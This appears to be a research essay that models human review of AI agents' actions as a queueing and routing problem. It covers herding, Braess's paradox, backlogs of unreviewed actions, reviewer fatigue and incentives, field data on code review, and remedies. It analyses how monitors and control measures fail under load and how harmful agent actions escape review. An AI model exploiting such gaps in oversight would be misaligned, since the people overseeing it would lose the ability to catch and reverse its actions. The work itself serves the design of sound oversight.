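In *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000), Mitzenmacher analysed how to choose among many servers when information about their queues is out of date. Choosing the shortest queue works best when the information is current. But in his simulations, even short gaps between updates made this strategy worse than choosing at random, especially when the servers were busy. He called the cause "herd behavior" and compared it to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, which then quickly gets the longest line.

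Ignoring most of the information can therefore help. Of the simple strategies Mitzenmacher compared, picking two servers at random and joining the one with the shorter listed queue worked best over a wide range of update intervals. Because different tasks compare different pairs, they don't all go to the same server. Comparing three servers was often worse than comparing two. When the information was very old, a purely random choice worked best.

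Herding also weakened when the age of the queue information varied between tasks. In one version, the information for every task was out of date by the same fixed time, and choosing the shortest queue again did badly. In another, the age had the same average but varied randomly from task to task. Choosing the shortest queue then worked well, partly because the information for some tasks was nearly current and partly because tasks that arrived together no longer all went to the same queue. Random numbers helped the Sol and Gemini agents for a similar reason.

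A central dispatcher can do even better by adding each item to the listed queue when it assigns the item, instead of waiting for the next update. In the example with ten reviewers, each listed queue would grow as it received items, so the 90 items would spread out. In Mitzenmacher's simulations with many servers and long gaps between updates, this method performed substantially better than comparing two random queues.

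Herding from old information differs from an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) draws this distinction and cites a 2017 model of two stations in which the queues rise and fall forever for a certain range of information delays. According to *PSP* (2026), routing on information that is only microseconds old can cause herding in data centres, because so much traffic arrives in that time. For a review pool, the relevant measure of delay is the number of items the agents submit between updates.

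### Three outcomes in the two-pool network

These experiments suggest three possible outcomes when a company adds the one-hour monitor to the two-pool network, with 6 items arriving per hour.

The agents might ignore the new route, as Luna and Haiku ignored the recovered server, and the delay would then stay at 2.5 hours. That is the best outcome in this network, but where a new route would reduce delay, ignoring it would waste its capacity.

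The agents might find the shortcut and settle into the equilibrium, as most of the people and the GPT-4o agents with summarised regrets did in the bridge game. Every item would then take three hours.

The agents might instead all choose the same route. Any route would then send some pool more than the 5 items an hour it can clear. The company would finish at most 5 items an hour instead of 6, and the backlog would grow by at least one item every hour until the agents spread out again. This is worse than the paradoxical equilibrium, and it could also happen without the monitor, because either of the old routes overloads its pool if every agent takes it.

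## When a review backlog becomes unsafe

Work piles up in front of human reviewers when agents crowd onto one route or a monitor flags more than the reviewers can handle. If agents have to wait for approval before acting, the backlog causes delay. It becomes unsafe when actions take effect before they are reviewed, as some human-written code changes do at Meta, because the backlog then consists of actions already in force that no reviewer has looked at.

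### Actions in force before review

Suppose agents don't wait for review, the human reviewers can again clear 20 flagged actions an hour, and one flagged action in ten is harmful. Reviewers can undo a harmful action only within an hour of its taking effect. By Little's law, the number of unreviewed actions in force is the number flagged per hour times the review delay in hours.

| Flagged actions per hour | Delay | Unreviewed actions in force | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions that become permanent |
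|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 min | 3 | 0.3 | one every 99 hours |
| 18 | 30 min | 9 | 0.9 | one every 4 hours |
| 19 | 60 min | 19 | 1.9 | one every 86 minutes |

The last column uses the earlier formula for the chance that a review takes longer than an hour. From the top row to the bottom, the number of flags rises by only about a quarter, but the number of harmful actions awaiting review rises sixfold, and the rate at which harmful actions become permanent rises about seventyfold. A company that tracked only its average backlog would miss most of the danger. At 25 flags an hour, the pool can't keep up, and eventually almost every harmful action becomes permanent before anyone sees it.

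Waiting for approval also keeps a backlog from growing without limit. The fleet of 103 agents described earlier slows down as more of its agents wait. If they carried on without approval, they wouldn't slow down, and a monitor that checks half of all actions would send the humans nearly 26 flags an hour. The backlog would then grow by almost six flags an hour.

The order of review matters too. Suppose that at 19 flags an hour, the software can pick out a group that makes up a fifth of the flagged actions but includes four fifths of the harmful ones, and reviewers always take actions from that group before the others. The average delay falls to 6.5 minutes for that group and rises to 73 minutes for the rest. The backlog is still 19 actions, but the number of harmful ones in it falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

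These figures assume that a reviewer who finds a harmful action can do something about it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. Without that authority, a reviewer who finds harm after the fact can only record it.

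### Denying what reviewers can't reach in time

*SARC* deals with slow review by giving every type of escalation a "reversibility window", the time someone has to undo the action before it becomes harder to undo. If no human can review the action within that window, the system must treat it as denied. The purchase order that lapses after 600 seconds follows this rule. *SARC* makes denial the default because allowing unreviewed actions would switch off human oversight whenever the reviewers were busy.

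The rule prevents an unsafe backlog at the price of blocking harmless work. To estimate that price, suppose that agents now wait for approval and the system denies any action whose review hasn't started within w hours. For a single reviewer with service rate μ and utilisation ρ = λ/μ, the share denied is

ρ(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρ²E), where E = e^(−(μ − λ)w)

as long as ρ isn't exactly 1. The next table applies this to the same pool with a ten-minute limit. It assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action they look at.

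| Flagged actions per hour | Share denied without review | Harmless actions denied per hour | Harmful actions denied per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11% | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 19 | 17% | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 28% | 6.2 | 0.69 |

Even at 25 flags an hour the queue stays short, because denied items leave it. If the system allowed those items instead, the harmless actions in the third column would go ahead, but so would the harmful ones in the fourth. Since one flagged action in ten is harmful, denial blocks nine harmless actions for each harmful one. Denial is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than nine times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is surely true of deleting a production database and probably false of sending a badly worded internal message.

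A denial by timeout can also stop more than the action under review. In the program loop that *SARC* specifies, a human refusal sends the agent back to make another plan, but a timeout ends the agent's run. If the agent has already spent an hour on the task, the company may lose that hour's work.

*SARC* lists lost throughput among the drawbacks of blocking, but its simulation is a poor test of how large the loss can get because the simulated operators were busy only about 42% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, about 4% of escalations would wait more than ten minutes at that load, compared with 37% for the two reviewers at 80% utilisation in the earlier table on shared queues.

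If actions take effect before review, denial has to mean that the system automatically undoes any action still unreviewed near the end of its window. That works for a code change that nothing else depends on yet, but not for an email.

### How rework lengthens the queue

The calculations so far treat review as a fixed amount of work. In practice, errors that get past a reviewer often come back as repairs, and the same people may have to make them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can either do tasks by hand or review drafts that an AI has produced. Their formula for the average wait before work on an item begins is

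mean wait = λq / (2C(C − λm))

Here m is the mean number of human hours an item takes, including any repairs, q is the mean of the square of those hours, and C is the hours of attention the team supplies per hour. Squaring gives long jobs extra weight. If one team spends an hour on every item and another spends no time on nine items and ten hours on the tenth, both have the same m. But the second team's q is ten times as large, and so is its wait. With exponential review times, q is 2m² and the wait is the same as in the single-reviewer formula used earlier.

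In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task done by hand takes about an hour and varies little. With AI, a review takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and each of those drafts takes another 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. The mean human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. The wait is longer with AI at any load below about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that, the time saved matters more than the extra variation. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

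The slowdown in this example depends heavily on its assumptions. The 42-minute wait doesn't include the work itself, which is shorter with AI, so the total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes with or without AI. The formula also counts a repair as part of the original review, as if the reviewer found out about the error immediately. If repairs came back later at random times as separate jobs, new items would wait about 33 minutes, no longer than without AI. The slowdown returns if repairs are rarer and longer. If only 5% of drafts need a repair but each repair takes seven hours, the mean human time is still 51 minutes, but new items wait about 70 minutes even with repairs counted separately.

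AI drafts can still help a team that is falling behind. When tasks arrive at 1.1 an hour, the team in the example can't keep up by hand. It can if it sends at least 61% of them through the AI, because each hour's tasks then take less than an hour of human time. Even instant drafts don't help if reviewing and fixing them takes longer in total than doing the work by hand.

### Fewer and shorter reviews under load

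A busy reviewer also has a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and then decides how long to spend on it. An hour of checking has a cost θ, because other items wait in the meantime. An error that escapes costs K, and checking reduces the remaining chance of an error at a rate κ per hour. The cheapest policy is to skip every draft for which π is below

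θ / (κK)

and to spend (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ) hours on each of the others. The busier the team, the higher θ is, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of drafts, one with more risky drafts. The riskier workload needs more checking, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer's time more valuable, so the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Their formula gives these times for individual drafts.

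| Estimated chance of an error | Review time with fewer risky drafts | Review time with more risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 min | none |
| 50% | 46 min | 13 min |

The reviewer stops checking a draft when its remaining chance of an error falls to the threshold, so every draft that gets any review leaves with the same remaining risk. That risk is 10.6% in the first workload and 32.9% in the second, but a log that recorded only whether a human had reviewed each item would show no difference between the two workloads.

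This result describes what a reviewer should do to minimise a particular cost, not what reviewers actually do. It also depends on the company's estimate of K. If an escaped error could be catastrophic, K is very large and the reviewer should check thoroughly under this rule even when the queue is long. A reviewer whose manager measures speed may act as if K were small.

### Moving the escalation threshold

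A platform can make the same trade-off before items reach a human. *Operating Imperfect AI* models a platform where each task arrives with a risk score and the platform either handles it automatically or escalates it. The best policy is to escalate a task when the expected cost of handling it automatically is at least the direct cost of a review plus the cost of adding one more item to the queue. The paper proves that the score needed for escalation never falls as the backlog grows.

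For example, suppose a wrong automatic decision costs €1,000 and a review costs €20. If the queue is empty and an extra item delays nobody, the platform should escalate any task with at least a 2% chance of error. If the queue is so long that another item causes €80 of delay, the platform should escalate only tasks with at least a 10% chance of error.

Suppose the model becomes less reliable, so that its true error rate is twice what its scores indicate. With the same €80 of delay, the score at which the platform should escalate a task falls from 10% to 5%. But more escalations are now likely to follow, and the queue may stay long for some time, which raises the cost of adding to it. If that cost rose to €180, the threshold would return to 10%, and above €180 it would be higher than before the model got worse. The proof that the threshold falls therefore relies on the assumption that the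 increase in immediate risk outweighs the increase in congestion. The paper argues that this is typical where errors cost far more than delays.

Raising the threshold shortens the queue by letting more tasks through without human review. If a company does this with agents' actions, its backlog will look healthier, but the actions that no longer join the queue may never be reviewed. Counting unreviewed actions in force would reveal this only if the count included actions the platform chose not to escalate.

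*Operating Imperfect AI* also identifies a point beyond which adjusting the threshold can't help. A company's safety standard requires some tasks to go to a human, and how many depends on the model's current reliability. If the long-run average rate of these mandatory reviews exceeds what the humans can complete, every policy either breaks the standard or lets the queue grow without limit. If the average rate is below their capacity, at least one policy meets the standard and keeps the average queue finite.

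A review backlog can be dangerous even when its average size is finite. Suppose the pool can complete 20 reviews an hour. It receives 15 tasks an hour when the model is working well and 40 when it isn't, and the model has a bad spell of four hours in every 40. The average is 17.5 tasks an hour, which is below capacity, but the backlog grows by 80 tasks during each bad spell and then takes about 16 hours to clear. If actions must wait for approval, the backlog causes long delays. If they take effect before review, dozens of unreviewed actions from a malfunctioning model remain in force for most of a day.

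### A reviewer who tires

*Operating Imperfect AI* assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes, and it advises sending them many more tasks while the model is unreliable. That advice is risky if heavy workloads make reviewers less accurate. Turan (2026) explores this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating a guard, a program that scores each of a coding agent's actions for risk and escalates those above a threshold.

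Turan assembled 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups count as dangerous. The simulated reviewer judges every action correctly up to a certain number of reviews. Turan calls this number capacity, though it measures stamina rather than reviews per hour. Beyond it, accuracy falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

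| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything | Dangerous actions let through at the best escalation rate | Best escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

In this model, more review capacity helps at either escalation rate, but more escalation can let more dangerous actions through. When the guard escalates everything, the reviewer uses the early, accurate reviews on harmless actions and is too tired to catch dangerous ones later. When the guard escalates about two thirds, it lets some dangerous actions through, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to make up for it.

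Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the fall in safety at high escalation rates follows from that assumption. The percentages depend on a difficult set of actions, a weak guard and one person's labels. They may also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly, full escalation would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them, a few points lower than Turan reports in each case.

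It is plausible that reviewers become less accurate as requests keep coming. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on automation research, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to them. It also cites evidence that experienced developers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. Reid and colleagues warn that this kind of overload can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it. None of this establishes how quickly accuracy falls or whether a break restores it, and the best escalation rate depends on both.

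In Turan's model, extra reviewers look more promising than extra escalations. With a capacity of 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly, one reviewer reviewing all 125 actions misses 52% of the dangerous ones. Two reviewers who share the actions miss about 23%, and five miss none. With five reviewers, escalating everything is the safest policy.

### Does a second reviewer make the first less careful?

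Those extra reviewers share the work, and each action still gets one review. A company might instead require two people to review the same action. Each may then put in less effort, knowing that the other is also checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security if each relies on the others.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of harmful actions. Two equally careful reviewers who make independent mistakes would together catch 96%. If working as a pair makes both less careful, they still do better than the lone reviewer as long as each catches more than about 55%, since 1 − 0.45² is just under 80%. So adding a second reviewer does harm only if the two rely on each other so much that their effort drops sharply, while a smaller drop just reduces the benefit.

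Whether the reviewers make independent mistakes may matter more. If both read the same AI-written summary, both will miss whatever it leaves out. Suppose half of the harmful actions a single reviewer misses are impossible to spot from the summary. Two equally careful reviewers would then catch 89% of harmful actions, rather than the 96% they would catch if their mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers who read the same summary could not raise that above 90%. A second reviewer who looked at the action itself would be more useful.

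Requiring two reviews per action also doubles the workload. With 15 flagged actions an hour, a pool that can do 20 reviews an hour would need to do 30, and its queue would grow without limit. The company would need at least twice as many reviewers to keep utilisation at 75%. Without hiring, the extra load could make reviewers rush, which is a different problem from reviewers relying on one another.

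### Motivation when errors are rare

Reviewers may also lose interest because there are so few errors to find. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the rarer an AI's errors are, the more a company has to pay people to stay vigilant. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep its overseers engaged.

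*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. A reviewer receives AI outputs that are wrong with probability p and chooses how much effort e to make, between 0 and 1. The company can't observe the effort, only whether the final answer is right. In a simple case, the reviewer catches a share e of the errors, effort costs the reviewer e²/2 euros per item, and the company pays R euros for each correct item. Increasing effort slightly raises expected pay at a rate of pR and the cost of effort at a rate of e, so the reviewer chooses e = pR. To get the reviewer to catch half of all errors, the company must pay €5 per correct item if 10% of outputs are wrong, €50 if 1% are wrong and €500 if 0.1% are wrong. The company pays most of that money for outputs that were already right.

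More elaborate schemes don't avoid the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on the accuracy of results, including one that depends on agreement between reviewers, must grow without limit as p approaches zero to sustain a given level of effort.

An added monitor can make human reviewers more or less careful, depending on which items it removes. Suppose 10 of every 100 items are harmful. If a new monitor blocks nine of the harmful items, the reviewers will find one harmful item in the remaining 91, and the payment needed to get them to catch half rises from €5 to about €45. If the monitor instead clears 80 of the harmless items, half of the remaining 20 are harmful, and the payment falls to €1. The second monitor also reduces the reviewers' workload by 80%, compared with 9% for the first. But it has to be right about which items are harmless, because nobody checks the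 ones it clears.

One objection to the result is that people don't work only for bonuses. An engineer may check an agent's code carefully because she will have to maintain it, or because she takes pride in her work. The Wharton summary argues that professional norms alone aren't enough when an AI rarely fails, but that is partly an empirical question that the mathematical result doesn't settle.

The proof also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the company could fine a reviewer €50 for each missed error, a reviewer facing a 1% error rate would again catch half the errors, and the average fine would be only 25 cents per item. Few companies could impose such fines, but the risk of losing a job or reputation may have a similar effect.

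Yin and colleagues offer a more practical solution, in which the company plants known errors and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is €10, the reviewer in the simple example again catches half of all errors. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per item, however rare real errors become. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Otherwise, they could put effort only into the items that carry a bonus.

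Planted items also take up reviewers' time. At 15 real items an hour, the average delay rises from 12 minutes to about 14 if planted items make up 5% of the queue. At 19 real items an hour, the same share brings the total to 20, the most the pool can clear, and the queue grows without limit.

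## Testing for the effect and adding capacity safely

Most of the slowdowns described so far come from calculations, simulations or laboratory games. Field studies of AI coding tools confirm that human review has become a bottleneck, but they don't show whether adding reviewers or monitors makes it worse.

### Twice the code, less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes.

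The company coped mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that engineers later reverted did not rise, although He and colleagues warn that many defects do not lead to reverts.

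At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold then fell because fewer changes went through the slow queue. For changes that received written human comments, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer between first human review and merge than the same developer's other changes, after adjusting for size and month.

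These percentages imply that commented reviews per reviewer rose by only about a tenth. The queue for those reviews still slowed, perhaps because the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, or because reviewers also had to approve many more changes without comment.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the standard formula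 with that elasticity is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

A bottleneck of this kind makes output level off, whereas in Braess's paradox adding a route increases delay. Testing for the paradox would require comparing the same workload with and without an added review route, and observing which routes agents choose. In both studies the workload grew, and in He and colleagues' company the review rules changed at the same time. Neither study, nor Meta's paper on RADAR, measured delay before and after a company added reviewers at a steady workload, so none of them can show whether extra reviewers have ever slowed a real fleet of agents.

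### ZCube, a network with fewer paths

*Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026) describes ZCube, a deployed data centre network that performs better with fewer routes between GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Data centres commonly provide many equally short paths between each pair of GPUs, through a top layer of switches. A fixed formula assigns each flow of data to a path without checking how busy that path is. ZCube removes the top layer and gives each pair a single path.

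Each chip connects to one "odd" switch and one "even" switch, and every odd switch links directly to every even switch. Data leaves through the sender's odd switch and arrives through the receiver's even switch. With 32 chips and four switches of each kind, the first even switch serves chips 1 to 8, while the first odd switch serves chips 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. If chips 1 to 8 all send data at once, their traffic spreads over all four odd switches, two chips on each. This helps because AI services often use one block of neighbouring chips to read prompts and another to write answers, and the first block sends large amounts of data to the second.

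Chen's team converted a cluster of about a thousand GPUs that serves the coding model GLM-5.1, without changing the chips or the software. Network equipment costs fell by 33% and throughput rose by 15%. The 99th-percentile wait for the first piece of an answer, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, fell by 40.6%.

This before-and-after comparison covers one cluster serving one family of models, and Chen's team did not switch back to the old network to see whether the gains disappeared. The conversion changed both the number of paths and which chips share a switch. Chen acknowledges that a badly designed single-path network would be just as immune to Braess's paradox, so the gain has to come from how ZCube spreads the load.

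Chen's simulation supports that explanation. When a quarter of the chips sent data to the rest, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the old network and 1.33 times in ZCube. But the comparison may be unfair to the old network, because the simulation puts neighbouring chips behind the same switch. The real network was "rail-optimized", which normally means that neighbouring chips connect to different switches.

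Chen also says that the old network's problem was not Braess's paradox in the strict sense, because the formula that assigned paths was not designed to find the fastest one. ZCube is better evidence that fixed routes can work well when a platform's traffic pattern is known. However, ZCube recovers from failures more slowly. It takes milliseconds to move traffic off a broken link and depends on a central controller, while the old network could do this in microseconds.

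### Switching the addition off and on

A company can test its own review system by switching the added route or reviewers off and on while the workload stays the same:

1. Alternate between "off" and "on" periods in random order, and ignore the first few days after each switch, while the queues and the agents' habits settle.
2. Compare periods with the same load. For a fixed fleet, this means the same number of agents, since longer delays make them submit less often.
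3. For every item, record its route, the time it spends at each stage, whether the system refuses it or lets it expire, and whether it comes back for rework. Include items still waiting at the end of a period, because leaving them out would hide some of the longest delays.
4. Repeat the test at other loads, since an addition that helps at one load can do harm at another.

The load must be the same before and after the change, because a small difference in load can reverse the result. Suppose a company adds the one-hour monitor to the two-pool network just as arrivals fall from 4 items an hour to 3. The delay drops from 2 hours and 20 minutes to 2 hours, so the monitor appears to have helped. If arrivals had stayed at 4, the monitor would have raised the delay to 3 hours.

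The test would take weeks because the average delay varies from week to week. At 6 items an hour with the monitor on, each pool is busy 80% of the time, and a bad morning can leave a backlog for most of a day. Standard formulas for single-server queues imply that the average delay over a week of round-the-clock review would typically differ from the long-run average by about 20 minutes. The monitor adds 30 minutes in this example, so the company would need at least two weeks with the monitor on and two with it off to be reasonably confident of detecting the effect. The company could measure the share of items using the shortcut much faster, since one day's 144 items would typically give it to within about four percentage points.

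The next table lists the pattern that each mechanism predicts when it causes harm, and a further change that would help confirm the cause.

| Mechanism | Pattern with the addition on | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Braess's paradox | Agents move to the new route, and all routes in use slow to about the same delay | Hold the old route shares while leaving the new route open |
| Slow reviewer in a shared queue | Less waiting in line, but very long reviews for some items | Use the slow reviewer only when the line is long |
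| Checks that depend on one another | Each check takes as long as before, but a long one starts later | Reorder the list |
| Direct and batch review | Agents leave the batches, which take longer to fill | Hold the old split |
| Monitor that flags more | More escalations per action, and only the human stage slows | Return to the old coverage |
| Choice of submission time | Same routes, but more items arrive close to the deadline | Release items at a steady rate |
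| Rerouting around full pools | More refusals and more reviewers per item | Reserve places for each pool's own items |
| Tired or rushed reviewers | More missed errors and more rework | Give the same reviewers fewer items |
| Herding | Shares swing back and forth, or one route stays much slower than another | Assign routes at random |

Some of these patterns can't be told apart by counting reviews. In the two-pool network, the monitor raises the number of human reviews per cleared item from 1 to 1.33, because a third of the items visit both pools. The number would also be 1.33 if no item used the shortcut but a third came back for a second review after rework. Route shares alone aren't enough either, because they stay the same in the departure-time paradox that de Palma and colleagues found.

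If actions take effect before review, the test itself can create an unsafe backlog of unreviewed actions. The company should set a limit on this backlog and end the test if the backlog reaches it.

### Central assignment

If the test points to selfish routing, the most direct remedy is for the platform to choose the routes to minimise total delay rather than each item's own delay.

The assignment needn't be exact. In the two-pool network with 6 items an hour, the best split is 3 and 3, with nothing on the shortcut and a delay of 2.5 hours. If the platform misjudged the pools and split the items 4 and 2, the average delay would be 2 hours and 47 minutes, still less than the 3 hours when agents choose their own routes. But items on the busier route would take 3 hours, so their agents would have a reason to get around the assignment. Enforcing the assignment requires taking route choice away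 from agents and keeping the central router running, since every item depends on it.

### Charging for the shortcut

A company can leave the choice to agents but charge them for the delay they cause. In the two-pool network, a fixed fee for using the monitor is enough, set so that agents treat it as equivalent to 30 minutes of delay. The table compares this fee with a cap of 1.5 items an hour entering the monitor. The delays don't include the fee.

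| Items arriving per hour | No monitor | Monitor, no controls | Monitor with fee | Monitor with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| 3 | 2 h 17 min | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h 3 min |
| 4 | 2 h 20 min | 3 h | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 14 min |
| 6 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 45 min |
| 7 | 2 h 40 min | 3 h | 2 h 40 min | 3 h |

With the fee, agents use the monitor only while a pool takes less than 30 minutes. This keeps most of the benefit at light loads and prevents the harm at heavier ones. At every load, the average delay is within about a minute of the best a central controller could achieve. Slowing the monitor by 30 minutes would also discourage agents from using it at 6 items an hour, but it would needlessly delay everyone who used it at light loads.

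The fee works only if agents take it into account. An agent instructed only to be fast will ignore it, and a team with a large budget may not care. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) note in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that road charges have worked mainly by reducing traffic rather than by moving it to better routes. A general charge for review could similarly lead teams to avoid review. Charging only for the shortcut avoids this problem because the old routes stay free.

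### Metering the shortcut or the fleet

The cap in the table needs less cooperation from agents, but the right limit depends on the load. At 4 items an hour, a cap of 1.5 is almost ideal. At 6, it removes only half the harm, and at 7 it has no effect, because only one item an hour would use the shortcut anyway.

The cap also has to turn items away instead of letting them wait for a place. At 4 items an hour, if agents could queue for the monitor, the line would grow until the shortcut took as long as the old routes. Every item would then take 2 hours and 27 minutes, which is longer than with no monitor.

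A company can also limit the number of agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) builds such a limit into a simulation of software teams. Most types of agent in the model need some of the developers' time for supervision, so a team can run only as many as its people can supervise. Herbold notes that running fewer than the maximum may sometimes be best, because it frees people for review and other work.

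Limiting the number of agents can shorten review delays with little loss of finished work. In the fleet of 103 agents described earlier, about 23 are waiting for reviewers at any time when the monitor checks half of all actions. If the times between flags are exponentially distributed, reducing the fleet to 90 agents shortens the average review delay from about 70 minutes to 37 and lowers finished work by only about 2%, from roughly 800 actions an hour to 780. The limit loses this advantage if the company later hires more reviewers without raising it.

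### Closing the shortcut

Closing the shortcut is the simplest remedy, and two road closures suggest that it can work. Nagurney and Nagurney mention that traffic flow improved when New York closed 42nd Street. Moreira and Zverovich write that major road investments in Stuttgart's city centre failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. These are anecdotes rather than controlled tests, and fewer people may have driven while the streets were closed.

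In the two-pool network, closing the shortcut saves half an hour per item when 6 items arrive per hour, and it requires no new equipment or staff. But when only one item arrives per hour, closing it adds 43 minutes per item. The company could instead open the shortcut only when fewer than about 3.5 items arrive per hour, the range in which it saves time.

### Steering agents with recommendations

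Carissimo and colleagues tried to steer agents without charging them or restricting their choices. They simulated a version of Braess's network with Q-learners, agents that keep a running estimate of how good each option is, like the simulated commuters described earlier. Before each choice, a recommender sends the agent a signal, and the agent keeps separate estimates for each signal. The recommender can compute which route the agent would take after each signal. If an agent has learned to cross the link after signal 1 but to take an old route after signal 2, the recommender can send signal 2. This steered even large groups to the lowest total travel time, and a larger set of signals gave the recommender more control.

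The method works only if agents' choices change with the signal and the company knows how each agent will respond. In theory, perfectly rational drivers would end up at the usual equilibrium whatever routes were recommended, and Carissimo and colleagues suspect that some better learning programs couldn't be steered this way either. Language models may respond in unexpected ways, as when a one-sentence warning made Ezaki and colleagues' agents crowd onto one road. A company would need to repeat the on-off test for every new message and model.

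### Where to add capacity

*Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks*, by Korilis, Lazar and Orda, recommends adding capacity across the whole network and favouring direct connections between the start and the destination. Altman and colleagues found a similar remedy in a model of mobile phones. Phones could do worse when they could also reach one another's base stations, but strengthening each phone's link to its own station raised throughput for all.

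The following table applies the rules to the two-pool network, with the monitor open and 6 items arriving per hour. "20% faster" means a 20% higher service rate, or the equivalent cut in a fixed time.

| Upgrade | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 3 h |
| Both pools 20% faster | 3 h |
| Monitor 20% faster | 3 h 10 min |
| Long tests 20% faster | 2 h 20 min |
| Pools, monitor and tests all 20% faster | 2 h 30 min |
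| New pool that can clear 3 items an hour on its own | 2 h 17 min |

Speeding up everything by 20% is safe because it has the same effect as running the old network on a faster clock. The network now does an hour's work in 50 minutes, and in that time it receives 5 items instead of 6. The old network took 3 hours at that load, so the upgraded one takes 2.5. More traffic never shortens the delay in this network, so a general upgrade always helps. It isn't necessarily the best use of money, because speeding up the long tests alone gives an even shorter delay, as the faster monitor draws more agents into the pools.

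The new pool follows the second rule. Its reviewers check each item thoroughly enough to clear it without a long test or a check by the monitor or another pool. At equilibrium, about 2.6 items an hour go to the new pool, and the rest take the shortcut through the existing pools, which are now less busy. If the company instead divided the same capacity of 3 reviews an hour between the two existing pools, the delay would stay at 3 hours.

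A smaller direct pool would do no harm, but it might not help either. If it could clear 2 items an hour, it would receive about 1.7 an hour, and more of the remaining agents would use the shortcut until the old pools were as slow as before. The delay would begin to fall only once the new pool could clear more than about 2.3 items an hour.
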